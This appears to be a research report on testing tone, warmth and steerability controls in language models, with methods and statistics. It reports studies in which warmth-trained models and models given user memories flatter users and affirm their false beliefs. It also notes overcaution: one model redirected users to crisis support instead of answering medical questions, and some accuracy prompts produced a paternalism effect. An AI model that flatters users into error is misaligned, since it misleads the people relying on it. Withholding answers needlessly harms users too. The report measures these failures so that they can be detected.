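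One question asked whether people owned stocks or funds outside a retirement account. Real respondents earning at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own them than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. The typical model's predictions depended almost entirely on the profile it was shown. The predicted gap between these income groups was 51 points when people were grouped by the income in the profile, and 2 points when they were grouped by their real income.

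When given each person's correct profile, the typical language model reproduced 76% of the real group differences in circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of those in attitudes. A simple statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same questions reproduced 92% and 77%. The language models also reversed some differences. Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the 11 language models predicted the opposite.

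Wang and colleagues found that the typical model's differences between groups were only about a fifth as large as the real ones, while Chen, Zhu and Zheng found differences two to four times too large. The way answers were collected may explain part of this discrepancy, since Wang and colleagues used the probability of every option. If a model answering an agree-or-disagree question gives "agree" a probability of 55% for one group and 45% for another, the gap is 10 points. If only its most likely answer is counted, the gap becomes 100 points. The studies also used different models and questions, so a developer shouldn't assume that a persona will understate group differences or that it will exaggerate them.

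A team that offers personas of real groups can run the same kind of test with four prompts: no personal information, the person's profile, their past answers, and their past answers with someone else's profile. It should compare the results with two baselines, which are always guessing the most common answer overall and guessing the most common answer among people with the same demographics. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that none of their four models predicted individuals' answers better than the demographic baseline.

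The test requires real answers to the questions being tested, so it can't directly verify a persona's views on a new subject. It also involves sensitive data. In one of the surveys that Wang and colleagues used, four demographic details singled out 0.1% of respondents, but adding eight past answers singled out 90%. Removing names would not be enough to make such prompts anonymous.

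## Checking that answers stay correct when the tone changes

A tone control should change how an answer reads without changing its facts. Testing this requires asking questions with known answers at every setting of the control. Ibrahim and colleagues published the main experiment of this kind in *Nature* in April 2026.

### Five models trained to be warm

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies to sound like a close and supportive friend. They instructed it to keep every fact the same. They then fine-tuned Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. The new versions scored higher on an automatic measure of warmth, and human raters also found them warmer.

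The original and warm models answered the same questions in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Each test supplied 500 questions except Disinfo, which has 125.

| Test | Subject | Rise in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medicine | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

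A regression that accounted for differences between models and tests put the average rise at 7.43 percentage points. In one example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a warm model asked about coughing during a heart attack replies that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". Most models correctly call the claim that coughing helps a hoax.

The questions also came with extra sentences that expressed a feeling, described the user's relationship with the chatbot, or raised or lowered the stakes. Half of all versions included a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

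| Message | Gap between warm and original models |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.43 points |
| With an emotion | 8.87 points |
| With sadness | 11.9 points |
| With admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 points |
| With a false belief | 11 points |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Most of the emotional effect came from sadness, since anger and happiness made no reliable difference on their own. A test with only neutral questions would have missed more than a third of the gap for sad users.

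Warm models affirmed users' false beliefs about 40% more often than the original models did, a gap of 11 percentage points. In the same analysis, the warm models also made more mistakes on questions with no belief or emotion attached, where the gap was 6.8 points. Roughly 4 of the 11 points therefore came from sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong.

### Percentage points and percentages

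A rise of 7.4 percentage points in the error rate can look small or alarming depending on the starting rate. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tests. The table applies this rise to both ends of that range and to a model that starts at 10%.

| Original errors | Warm errors | Rise in points | Relative rise in errors | Relative fall in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
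| 4% | 11.4% | 7.4 | 185% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 17.4% | 7.4 | 74% | 8.2% |
| 35% | 42.4% | 7.4 | 21% | 11.4% |

In the experiment, errors rose by an average of 60.3% in relative terms across the tests. The largest relative rises were on tests where the original models made few mistakes, such as Disinfo.

Percentage points and relative percentages are easy to mix up. The *Nature* abstract gives error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, while a press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describes the warm models as up to 30% less accurate. If a model gets 80% of answers right, a fall of 30 points leaves 50%, but a relative fall of 30% leaves 56%. The range of 10 to 30 points can't describe the average increases, which were all below 9 points for the plain questions. It probably refers to the worst combinations of model, test and message. A report on a control should give the error rates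 with and without it, so that readers can work out either figure.

### Ruling out other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the new style is, so the researchers ran several checks.

Four of the five warm models did no worse than the originals on standard benchmarks, which suggests that training hadn't simply made them less capable. The exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) later found slightly more damage, with modest MMLU declines in all its models.

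The warm answers were 143 characters shorter on average, and shorter answers were wrong slightly more often, by 0.32 points for every 100 characters. The difference in length therefore accounts for only about half a point. With length held constant, the effect of warmth was still 6.99 points.

In the most informative check, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and neutral instead of warm. Depending on the model and the message, the error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

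The cold models also help answer the objection that GPT-4o may have introduced mistakes while rewriting the replies. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6% of the rest could have contained a changed fact. Rewriting introduced errors in *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), where models edited doctors' messages to patients to make them more empathetic. The edited versions of short messages contained 1.45 to 1.9 times as many facts as the originals. Most of the models made up some of the added facts, though Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly didn't.

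But according to an earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any mistakes in the warm replies would probably have carried over, but the models trained on the cold replies stayed accurate.

The cold versions are an imperfect control. Cold replies are also more concise than warm ones. GPT-4o's cold version was trained with a lower learning rate than its warm version, so training may have changed it less. The two smallest models, Llama 8B and Mistral Small, had no cold version.

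### A study that blames the training data

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) adds a control that the *Nature* study lacked. The researchers fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on conversations from the same source, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. If warmth causes the errors, the models trained on the original replies should lose less accuracy. The table shows the change in percentage points from each model before fine-tuning.

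| Model | Test | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | −2 | −6 |
| | TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 |
| | MedQA | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | −5 | −9 |
| | TruthfulQA | −9 | −6 |
| | MedQA | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | TriviaQA | −14 | −5 |
| | TruthfulQA | −3 | −2 |
| | MedQA | −10 | −9 |

The models lost about 6 points either way, averaged over the nine rows. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

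The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues had cold versions of only their larger models, while Shi and colleagues tested only small models, which fine-tuning may damage more easily. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations and tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions instead of open-ended ones. Fine-tuning on these conversations may harm small models whatever the tone, while in larger ones warmth may cause most of the harm.

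Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also count against warmth. Their second experiment used training questions closer to the tests. One version had warm replies throughout, and the other matched the tone to the task, with direct answers for mathematics and firm ones for false claims. They measured honesty by testing whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The uniformly warm version scored 9 to 23 points below the untrained model in all three cases, and also below the version with matched tones. In the first experiment, however, warm replies had led to slightly better honesty scores than the original replies.

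When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to the questions, honesty scores rose in all six model versions they tested, but medical reasoning got worse in five. The untrained Llama model's medical score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering.

### Asking for warmth in a prompt

Choosing a warmer setting in a menu, such as ChatGPT's, probably only adds an instruction to the prompt, which is different from fine-tuning a model for warmth. None of these experiments tested such a setting.

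The closest evidence comes from a test in which Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of their original models a system prompt asking them to behave like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and to validate feelings. Accuracy still fell in some cases, but usually by less than after fine-tuning, and less consistently across models and tests. The largest falls were 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B, both when the user stated a false belief. The prompt asked for much more warmth than most people would expect from a menu option for a warmer tone, so a milder instruction may do less harm.

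Shi and colleagues tried the same prompt on two other models, alongside a plain prompt that ruled out emotional language.

| Model | Test | Plain prompt | Warm prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | General knowledge | 73.2% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 39.0% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical reasoning | 43.4% | 21.7% |

The same long prompt improved Llama's mathematics score and halved its medicine score. Shi and colleagues suspect that it happened to encourage more careful working on the mathematics problems. On GPT-4o-mini, a prompt that asked for warmth only on emotional subjects and directness on factual ones kept the mathematics score within about a point of the plain prompt's and gave the best general-knowledge score. A developer who wants a warm product should probably start with an instruction like that.

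Prompts can also reduce sycophancy in current assistants. *FIGS* (2026) tested accuracy instructions on four assistants, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.6. Every version of the instructions cut sycophantic failures, by 22 to 65 points, and the longest, at 1,559 words, brought them down to 10% or less. But even a three-sentence version increased failures on a second measure in three of the four assistants, an effect the paper calls a paternalism trap. Accuracy instructions should therefore also be tested for side effects.

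### When the model has information about the user

A warmth setting often works alongside memory, and personal details can make a model more agreeable even when the tone setting doesn't change. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students. They then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was in the wrong.

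| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |

The paper writes these increases with a percent sign, but they are percentage points, so Gemini's rate rose from 30% to about 75%. Llama 4 Scout reacted to the full conversations instead, and its rate rose by 25 points. Its rate also rose by 15 points with unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user, so some of the effect may come from the prompt's length.

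Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a smaller average effect in 14 models. They counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. A matching user profile placed directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. A long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly, so length alone didn't cause the increase in these models.

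Personal details don't always affect factual answers. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models law and philosophy questions along with a user's firm belief in a wrong answer. Adding a profile of the user's age, job and personality didn't systematically make the models more likely to accept the wrong answer. When users asked for personal advice, the profile made replies more emotionally validating but also more likely to challenge how the user saw the problem. In debates, it made the models more open to the user's side.

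This null result probably depends on what the profile contains. A user's age and personality don't point to any particular answer, but a stored memory can. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) placed a memory suggesting a wrong answer before factual questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy when software extracted memories from past chats than when the model read the chats themselves, possibly because a short summary keeps the user's misconception but drops the discussion around it. Tests should therefore include memories that contain mistakes as well as harmless personal details.

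### Formality, brevity and the user's own tone

Other style instructions can remove content without making any statement false, so a test that only looks for errors would miss the loss. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) measured how comprehensive the answers of a Llama and a Qwen model were under instructions that companies often use. A strictly professional tone reduced comprehensiveness by 12% to 20%, and an instruction to hedge reduced it by about 26%. Plain language reduced it by 33% to 50%, though according to the paper, part of that drop has other causes.

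Instructions to be brief can change which model does best, according to *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026). The same instruction shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' by 15%. A developer who switches models can't assume a "concise" setting will have the same effect on length or accuracy.

The tone of the user's own message can matter too. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) put polite, rude, flattering or threatening sentences before 570 MMLU questions and asked for a single-letter answer.

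| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% (threatening) | 81.3% (neutral) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% (neutral) | 90.7% (threatening) |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2% (threatening) | 82.4% (neutral) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% (flattering) | 73.0% (polite) |

No tone was best for every model, and the results also differed between experiments. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o did best with rude prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with neutral ones. In Dobariya and Kumar's earlier test, neutral prompts were the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The later test told Gemini to reason step by step, which may explain the difference. There is no good reason to advise users to be rude or polite to improve accuracy.

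### How to run the test

A team that wants to check a warmth setting can do it like this:

1. Choose open-ended questions with known answers, including some the model gets wrong. In a smaller test by Dobariya and Kumar, with 50 questions, GPT-5-nano scored above 99% whatever the tone. On their 570 MMLU questions, where it made more mistakes, its accuracy varied by 11 points.
2. Write several versions of each question: the question alone, with a sad remark, with a wrong belief, and with both. Add a version with a *correct* belief, to catch a model that has learned to contradict everyone.
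3. Ask every version at every setting, in a new chat each time. Repeat some of them with a user profile or memory switched on.
4. Include the opposite tone and a neutral instruction of about the same length. If accuracy falls with all of them, the extra text may be the problem and not the warmth. For a fine-tuned model, also train a copy on the original replies, as Shi and colleagues did.
5. Check that the tone actually changed. A setting that does nothing will pass any test of accuracy.
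6. Mark the answers without showing the marker which setting produced them, and have people check a sample. Count refusals and missing points separately from errors.

With three settings, five versions, 500 questions and three draws of each, this takes 22,500 answers.

#### Comparing the answers in pairs

The statistics should compare each question with itself, since some questions are much harder than others. Suppose 500 questions give these results under Default and More:

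| | Right under More | Wrong under More |
|---|---|---|
| Right under Default | 395 | 45 |
| Wrong under Default | 20 | 40 |

Errors rise from 60 to 85, or from 12% to 17%. That is 5 percentage points, or a relative rise of 42%.

McNemar's test, which Ibrahim and colleagues used, leaves out the 435 questions on which the settings agree. If warmth made no difference, each of the other 65 would be equally likely to favor either setting. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 45 to 20 would then be about 0.3%. Treating the answers as two unrelated samples would give about 2.5%, because that method doesn't account for both settings being tested on the same questions.

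The size of the effect matters more than the chance figure. With *b* for the 45 questions that went wrong, *c* for the 20 that went right and *n* for all 500:

difference = (b − c) / n = 5 points

margin of error = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 3.1 points

The true rise is therefore probably between about 2 and 8 points. The team should repeat this for each version of the question, because a setting that is harmless on plain questions can still cause errors when the user is sad or mistaken.

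Cochran's Q test first checks whether accuracy differs among the three settings. McNemar's test then compares More with Default and Less with Default. Making two comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so Holm's correction doubles the smaller p-value. The larger p-value stays the same unless the doubled one exceeds it, in which case both take the doubled value.

McNemar's test requires one answer per question at each setting. If the team draws several answers per question, it can average them and calculate the margin of error from how much those averages vary between questions. Drawing more answers per question doesn't make up for having too few questions. Dobariya and Kumar based most of their tests on ten runs of the same 570 questions, so the statistically significant 1.3-point difference they found for Gemini 2.5 Flash would probably recur on those questions but might not appear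 on new ones.

A result of "no significant difference" needs a margin of error too. If 30 answers out of 500 got worse and 30 got better, the estimated effect would be zero, but a true loss of up to 3 percentage points would still be plausible. If the same share of answers differed in correctness between settings, narrowing that margin to 1 point would take about 4,600 questions.

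## Testing whether people can reach a chosen target

A control can work well on scripted requests and still not give users the output they want. They may describe their target poorly, leave out something important, or give up after two tries. To measure this, a tester has to recruit people and know what each of them is aiming for.

### Two reasons a user falls short

Vafa and colleagues split a user's shortfall into two parts. Let X be all possible texts and S the texts that the model can produce. The reward r(x) is how much the user values a text x, and h is the text they end up with. Write best(X) and best(S) for the highest reward available in each set. The shortfall is best(X) − r(h), and adding and subtracting best(S) splits it in two:

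best(X) − r(h) = [best(X) − best(S)] + [best(S) − r(h)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap, which is what the user loses because the model can't write anything better. The second is the steerability gap, which is what the user loses by not getting the best text the model could have written. Neither can be negative, because S is a subset of X and h is in S.

Suppose someone wants warm, slightly wry interview advice and would rate the ideal version 10 out of 10. They would give the model's best possible version a 9, but after a few prompts they have only a 6. The 4-point shortfall consists of a producibility gap of 1 and a steerability gap of 3, so a better control could raise the rating by up to 3 points. If the model's best possible version were also a 6, the whole shortfall would be a producibility gap, and no control could reduce it.

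A language model's softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle the model can produce almost any text, and the producibility gap disappears. The gap is only useful if S means the texts that the model has a reasonable chance of writing when given a suitable prompt.

### Why the target comes from the model

A tester usually can't observe a user's rewards or find the best text in S. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by generating an output *g* from the model and asking a person to get the same model to reproduce it. The reward is then higher the closer a text x is to *g*:

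r(x) = −d(g, x)

Here *d* is the distance between two outputs, as judged by other people. The model has already produced *g*, so best(S) and the producibility gap are both 0. The steerability gap is 0 − (−d(g, h)) = d(g, h). Unlike a distance between attribute values, *d* can reflect any difference the judges notice.

### Copying a headline

In the language-model study, each model rewrote real news headlines in a particular style and tone. Participants saw the original and the rewritten version, which was their target. They had five attempts to write instructions that would turn the original into the target, without using words found only in the target. Sixty-two people worked on 118 targets, and 70 others gave 2,030 ratings.

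| Model | Average satisfaction, from 1 to 4 | Raters very satisfied | Last attempt closer than first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.54 | 15% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.59 | 21% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.48 | 17% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 2.65 | 17% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.48 | 19% | 42% |

Overall, raters were very satisfied 17% of the time according to the paper's text, or 18% according to its table. Their average satisfaction was 2.54, about halfway between "somewhat unsatisfied" and "somewhat satisfied", so the typical result was mediocre.

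People's last attempts were closer to the target than their first attempts 47% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The paper reports a standard error of 3 points, but this seems to have been calculated as if several ratings of the same pair of headlines were independent. With 118 targets, the margin of error could be as wide as 9 points either way, so people may have improved a little. There were also too few targets per model, about 24, to rank the models.

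One participant's attempts show how revision can go wrong. The target headline was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant first asked for something like a sceptical scientific article, and the model's headline included "Artistic Evolution: A Critical Examination". They couldn't type "Sopranos", so they asked the model to highlight the artist's high-pitched voice, and it wrote about high notes. They kept adding requests to the same instruction. The fifth headline included Michael Gandolfini's full name but no longer mentioned a critical analysis, and the first was arguably closer to the target.

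### What the image study adds

In the larger part of the research, 277 people used ten image generators to try to reproduce 554 target images, with five attempts at each. Raters were dissatisfied with 60% of the results and very satisfied with 10%. Participants improved with repeated attempts, but not reliably. The fifth image was closer to the target than the first 62% of the time, ranging from 51% to 74% across the generators.

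This study also helps show whether the user or the model caused a miss. Raters read a participant's prompt and judged whether it better described the target or the image the model made from it. They chose the target for 54% of first prompts and 62% of fifth prompts. In these cases the participant had described the target reasonably well, but the model hadn't followed the description.

A team testing a text control can do the same by showing raters an instruction, the target and the output. If raters find that the instruction fits the target better than the output, the team should improve how the model follows instructions. If they find that it fits the output better, the user probably left something out, and a menu or a question might help.

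#### Learning or luck

Participants' best images were, on average, 23% higher than their first ones on an automatic similarity score. But anyone who generates five images will probably get one better than the first, even if they learn nothing.

To estimate how much of the gain was luck, Vafa and colleagues took the participant's first prompt from each of 100 sessions and had GPT-4o write variations of it without any information about the target or the first image. With as many attempts as the participants had, GPT-4o achieved 52% of the human improvement. With 20 variations, it achieved 87%.

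GPT-4o had instructions to make the prompts more detailed, which probably helps with most target images, so this doesn't mean that half of the human gain was pure luck. Running the first prompt five times unchanged would separate the benefit of new wording from the benefit of having more images to choose from.

#### Do people learn to prompt a particular model?

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, found clearer signs that people adapt. They gave 1,893 people ten tries at copying an image with either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, both OpenAI image generators. People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the image, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

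The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3. The better model alone accounted for about half of the gain. The other half came from the prompts people wrote for DALL-E 3, which were 24% longer on average. Those prompts gave no significant benefit on DALL-E 2. A company that keeps its old preset instructions after changing models may therefore miss part of what the new model can do, and rerunning old prompts is an easy way to check.

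A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge, which removed 58% of the newer model's advantage. GPT-4 often added details that weren't in the target or changed the prompt's meaning. Blind rewording seems to help in Vafa and colleagues' study and hurt in Jahani and colleagues' study, but the first kept the best of several rewrites, while the second used one rewrite of each prompt. A product that rewrites requests should show users the new version and let them reject it.

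### Choosing instead of describing

Some targets are easier to recognise than to describe. In another study, 500 people used an older image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some typed a new prompt for each of their five attempts. Others typed only the first prompt, then in each of the next four rounds picked one of two suggested variations or kept the current image. In one version of this second method, the software had learned from 60,000 sessions with a simulated user how large a change to suggest in each round.

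| Method | Average gain, general images | Share improved | Average gain, tile patterns | Share improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing new prompts | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing, without the learned sizes | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing, with the learned sizes | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

With the learned sizes, choosing produced more than twice as much improvement as typing. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the software trained on the same similarity score that the researchers used to measure the results. Participants could also keep a good image when choosing, while typing gave them a new one each time, and only the last one counted.

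Being able to keep a good result is useful in itself. A writing tool can easily offer this by showing two variations beside the current draft and letting the user keep the draft. But the benefit may be smaller for text than for pictures, because comparing three paragraphs takes longer than comparing three pictures.

### Is this a fair test of a control?

#### A random output as a goal

Most people would accept many different versions of the text they ask for. Someone who wants warm interview advice might accept hundreds, so a test that requires a particular one can exaggerate the steerability gap. Raters can reduce this problem by judging how satisfied they would be with the result instead of how similar it is to the target, as they did in the main study.

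A visible target also makes the task easier in one way, because participants can keep checking it, whereas real users often start with only a rough idea. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) therefore gave 75 people a writing task and a choice of topics, but no target. One participant complained that a model removed an entire idea when asked to adjust it.

Another approach lets people choose their own goals. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), participants thought of a design for a given scenario, then rated how well the image matched what they had wanted. This is more realistic, but people may adjust their goal to fit what the tool gives them. Asking them to write the goal down before their first prompt makes such changes easier to detect.

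The targets also determine what the test covers. The headline study shows how well people can copy unusual headline styles, which few users need to do. A team testing a warmth setting should take common requests from its own users, have the model answer them at various levels of warmth and length, and use those answers as targets.

#### The ban on words from the target

Without the ban, a participant could paste in the target and tell the model to repeat it. They would get a perfect score without testing whether they could steer the model. But the ban also blocks words people would naturally use. Someone who wants a critical analysis would ask for one, but the participant with the Gandolfini headline had to find another way to say it.

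Banning words from the target in prompts makes the task artificial and probably makes language models look harder to steer than they are. The ban can't explain the poor results with images, because participants could describe the target image in any words they liked. For longer texts, a milder rule would allow single words from the target but reject any prompt that shares four or more words in a row with it. Tests of sliders or menus don't need a ban if participants can't type.

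#### A model with only one output

A model that answers every prompt with the same sentence would get a perfect score, because the target would be that sentence and every attempt would reproduce it. If the user with the interview rated the sentence 2 out of 10, the steerability gap would be 0 and the producibility gap would be 8.

Vafa and colleagues showed a milder version of this by restricting an image model's random seeds, the numbers that determine the random part of each image. With fewer seeds, people got closer to the model's own images, but the model did not get as close to images made by other models. A language model that writes in only one style could look easy to steer for the same reason.

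When comparing models, a team should therefore also give them all the same targets, as Jahani and colleagues did. Those targets came from photo and graphics libraries, so the results combine both gaps. To separate the gaps roughly, the team can have a skilled prompter make many attempts at a user's goal and ask the user to rate the best one. If the user rates it 8 out of 10 and rated their own result 6, the steerability gap is at least 2 and the producibility gap at most 2, since the model may be able to write something better still.

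### What makes prompting hard for beginners

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which predates the current models, studied people without AI expertise as they designed chatbot prompts. The participants struggled to make systematic progress. They tended to write instructions as if to another person, rarely gave examples, and drew general conclusions from single results.

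*How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) found that 120 beginning programmers had trouble both writing and editing prompts. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the information in a student's prompt mattered more than its technical vocabulary, and that students got stuck making trivial edits. If the same is true of tone, giving users more adjectives to choose from won't help those who haven't said who the text is for.

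People may also stop editing if their edits have unpredictable effects. In *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), a study of prompts for 3D scenes, several participants decided that small adjustments didn't work and started again with a new prompt each time. This suggests that a control should make small changes predictable before allowing large ones.

Experience still seems to help with newer models. Anthropic (2026) reports that long-standing users of Claude are more likely to have successful conversations. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that, across more than a million conversations, people with at least six months' experience had a 10% higher success rate. The Decoder reports a gap of about 4 percentage points after adjustment for differences such as task and model. The adjustment can't account for people who got poor results and stopped using Claude, so practice may explain only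 part of the gap.

### Newer studies with people

The largest recent study was about medical advice rather than style, but it shows the same difference between what a model can produce and what people get from it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of ten medical cases. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used any other source they liked.

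| Stage | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model alone, with the full description | 94.9% on average |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| In the participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from participants leaving necessary information out of their first message, which happened in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. Participants also failed to use correct suggestions from the model. Its replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and the conditions participants chose weren't much more likely to be correct. The control group named a relevant condition more often than the people using a model.

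Simulated users did better than real people, and the simulated results only weakly predicted where real people would fail, so an LLM can't replace participants in this kind of test. In a University of Oxford press release (2026), senior author Adam Mahdi compares testing AI systems with diverse, real users to running clinical trials for new drugs.

Simulated users can still be useful for training. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to ask better questions. They hid details from full image descriptions and rewarded the model for recovering them from a simulated user. They then had 76 people describe photographs over 456 rounds. In each round, the assistant asked questions until the participant chose to stop, then wrote the final description for an image generator.

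| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the description's similarity to the reference | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |

The baseline for the gains is each participant's first request. Those requests had a median of 74 words, and people could look at the photograph throughout, but they left out details that they could have supplied if asked a good question. A writing assistant could similarly ask whether the whole reply should be warmer or only the ending.

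The photographs didn't come from the image generator, so this study doesn't isolate steerability. It also measured similarity with automatic scores and used no human raters. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the headline study with the strongest models of 2026. Those models may well do better than 17%, but it isn't clear by how much.

### Setting up a test

A team could test a new warmth setting against a plain text box, using the same model for both, as Mallavarapu and Gu did with their sliders. The main choices are these:

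1. **Participants.** Recruit people who didn't build the setting, and report beginners and regular users separately. Each person should try both versions, in random order and with different targets. Pranav M R and colleagues fitted six rounds into a median session of 53 minutes.
2. **Number of targets.** When raters choose which of two outputs is closer, the margin of error is at most about 98/√n percentage points, where *n* is the number of independent pairs. With 100 pairs it is about 10 points, and with 400 it is about 5. Several pairs from one person aren't fully independent, so the team should plan for more.
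3. **Attempts.** Allow about five, and keep every output. Report the first, the last and the one that the participant would actually use. If the team also reports the best, one set of raters should pick it and another should score it, because the highest of several noisy ratings is usually too high.
4. **Comparisons for luck.** Generate five replies from each participant's first request unchanged, and five from blind rewordings. If these come as close to the target as the participant did, the later attempts added little.
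5. **Blind raters.** Show raters the target and two outputs in random order, without the prompts, the control or the attempt numbers. Now and then, one of the outputs should be an exact copy of the target. In their image survey, Vafa and colleagues included copies to show raters what a perfect match looks like, and copies can also reveal careless ratings.
6. **Pay.** Jahani and colleagues paid $4 for the task and another $8 to people whose best image was in the top 20%. A bonus keeps people trying, but it can make results look better than they would in everyday use, when many people would stop sooner.

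#### Measured success and felt success

The team should ask participants how well they did, but keep their answers separate from the raters' scores. Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues show why in *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, where 29 science journalists wrote a social media post with ChatGPT-3.5 before and after a two-hour course on prompting. After the course, the journalists rated their own expertise higher but found ChatGPT less helpful.

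Subject experts then rated the posts' accuracy, and ordinary readers rated qualities such as clarity and engagement. The change in accuracy depended on the article's difficulty, and the readers' ratings were mixed. The study had no untrained group, so some of the changes may have come from practice. Even so, the journalists' increased confidence was a poor indicator of the quality of their posts.

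Participants may also be happy with a text that raters judge to be far from the target. They may not care about the missing details, or they may not have noticed them. To find out which, the team can show them the target and their final text side by side and ask which differences they would want to fix. In the last round, each participant should use a goal from their own work and write it down before starting, because only they can judge whether the result is good enough to use.

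## Scoring steerability and correctness together

Suppose that 90 of 100 answers have the requested tone and 70 are correct. These two counts don't show how many answers a user would be happy with. Ten answers lack the tone, and even if all ten are correct, the other 60 correct answers must have it. At most, all 70 correct answers have it. So between 60 and 70 answers are both. With *N* answers, of which *T* have the tone and *C* are correct, the limits are:

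larger of 0 and (T + C − N) ≤ both ≤ smaller of T and C

If tone and correctness were independent, the expected number of answers with both would be 63. If extra warmth causes mistakes, the number will be nearer 60, and if difficult questions harm both, it will be nearer 70. The range widens as the two rates approach 50%. When half the answers have the tone and half are correct, the number with both could range from none to half.

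Joint success is the share of answers that have the requested tone and are correct. To measure it, a tester has to rate tone and correctness on the same answers, which few published tests do.

The problem grows with each extra requirement. Most models in *ComplexIF* (2026) met all three constraints in a request only about a third as often as they met a single constraint. The share of individual constraints they met hardly changed, so an average over constraints would have hidden the decline that users notice.

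### Does reasoning training weaken instruction following?

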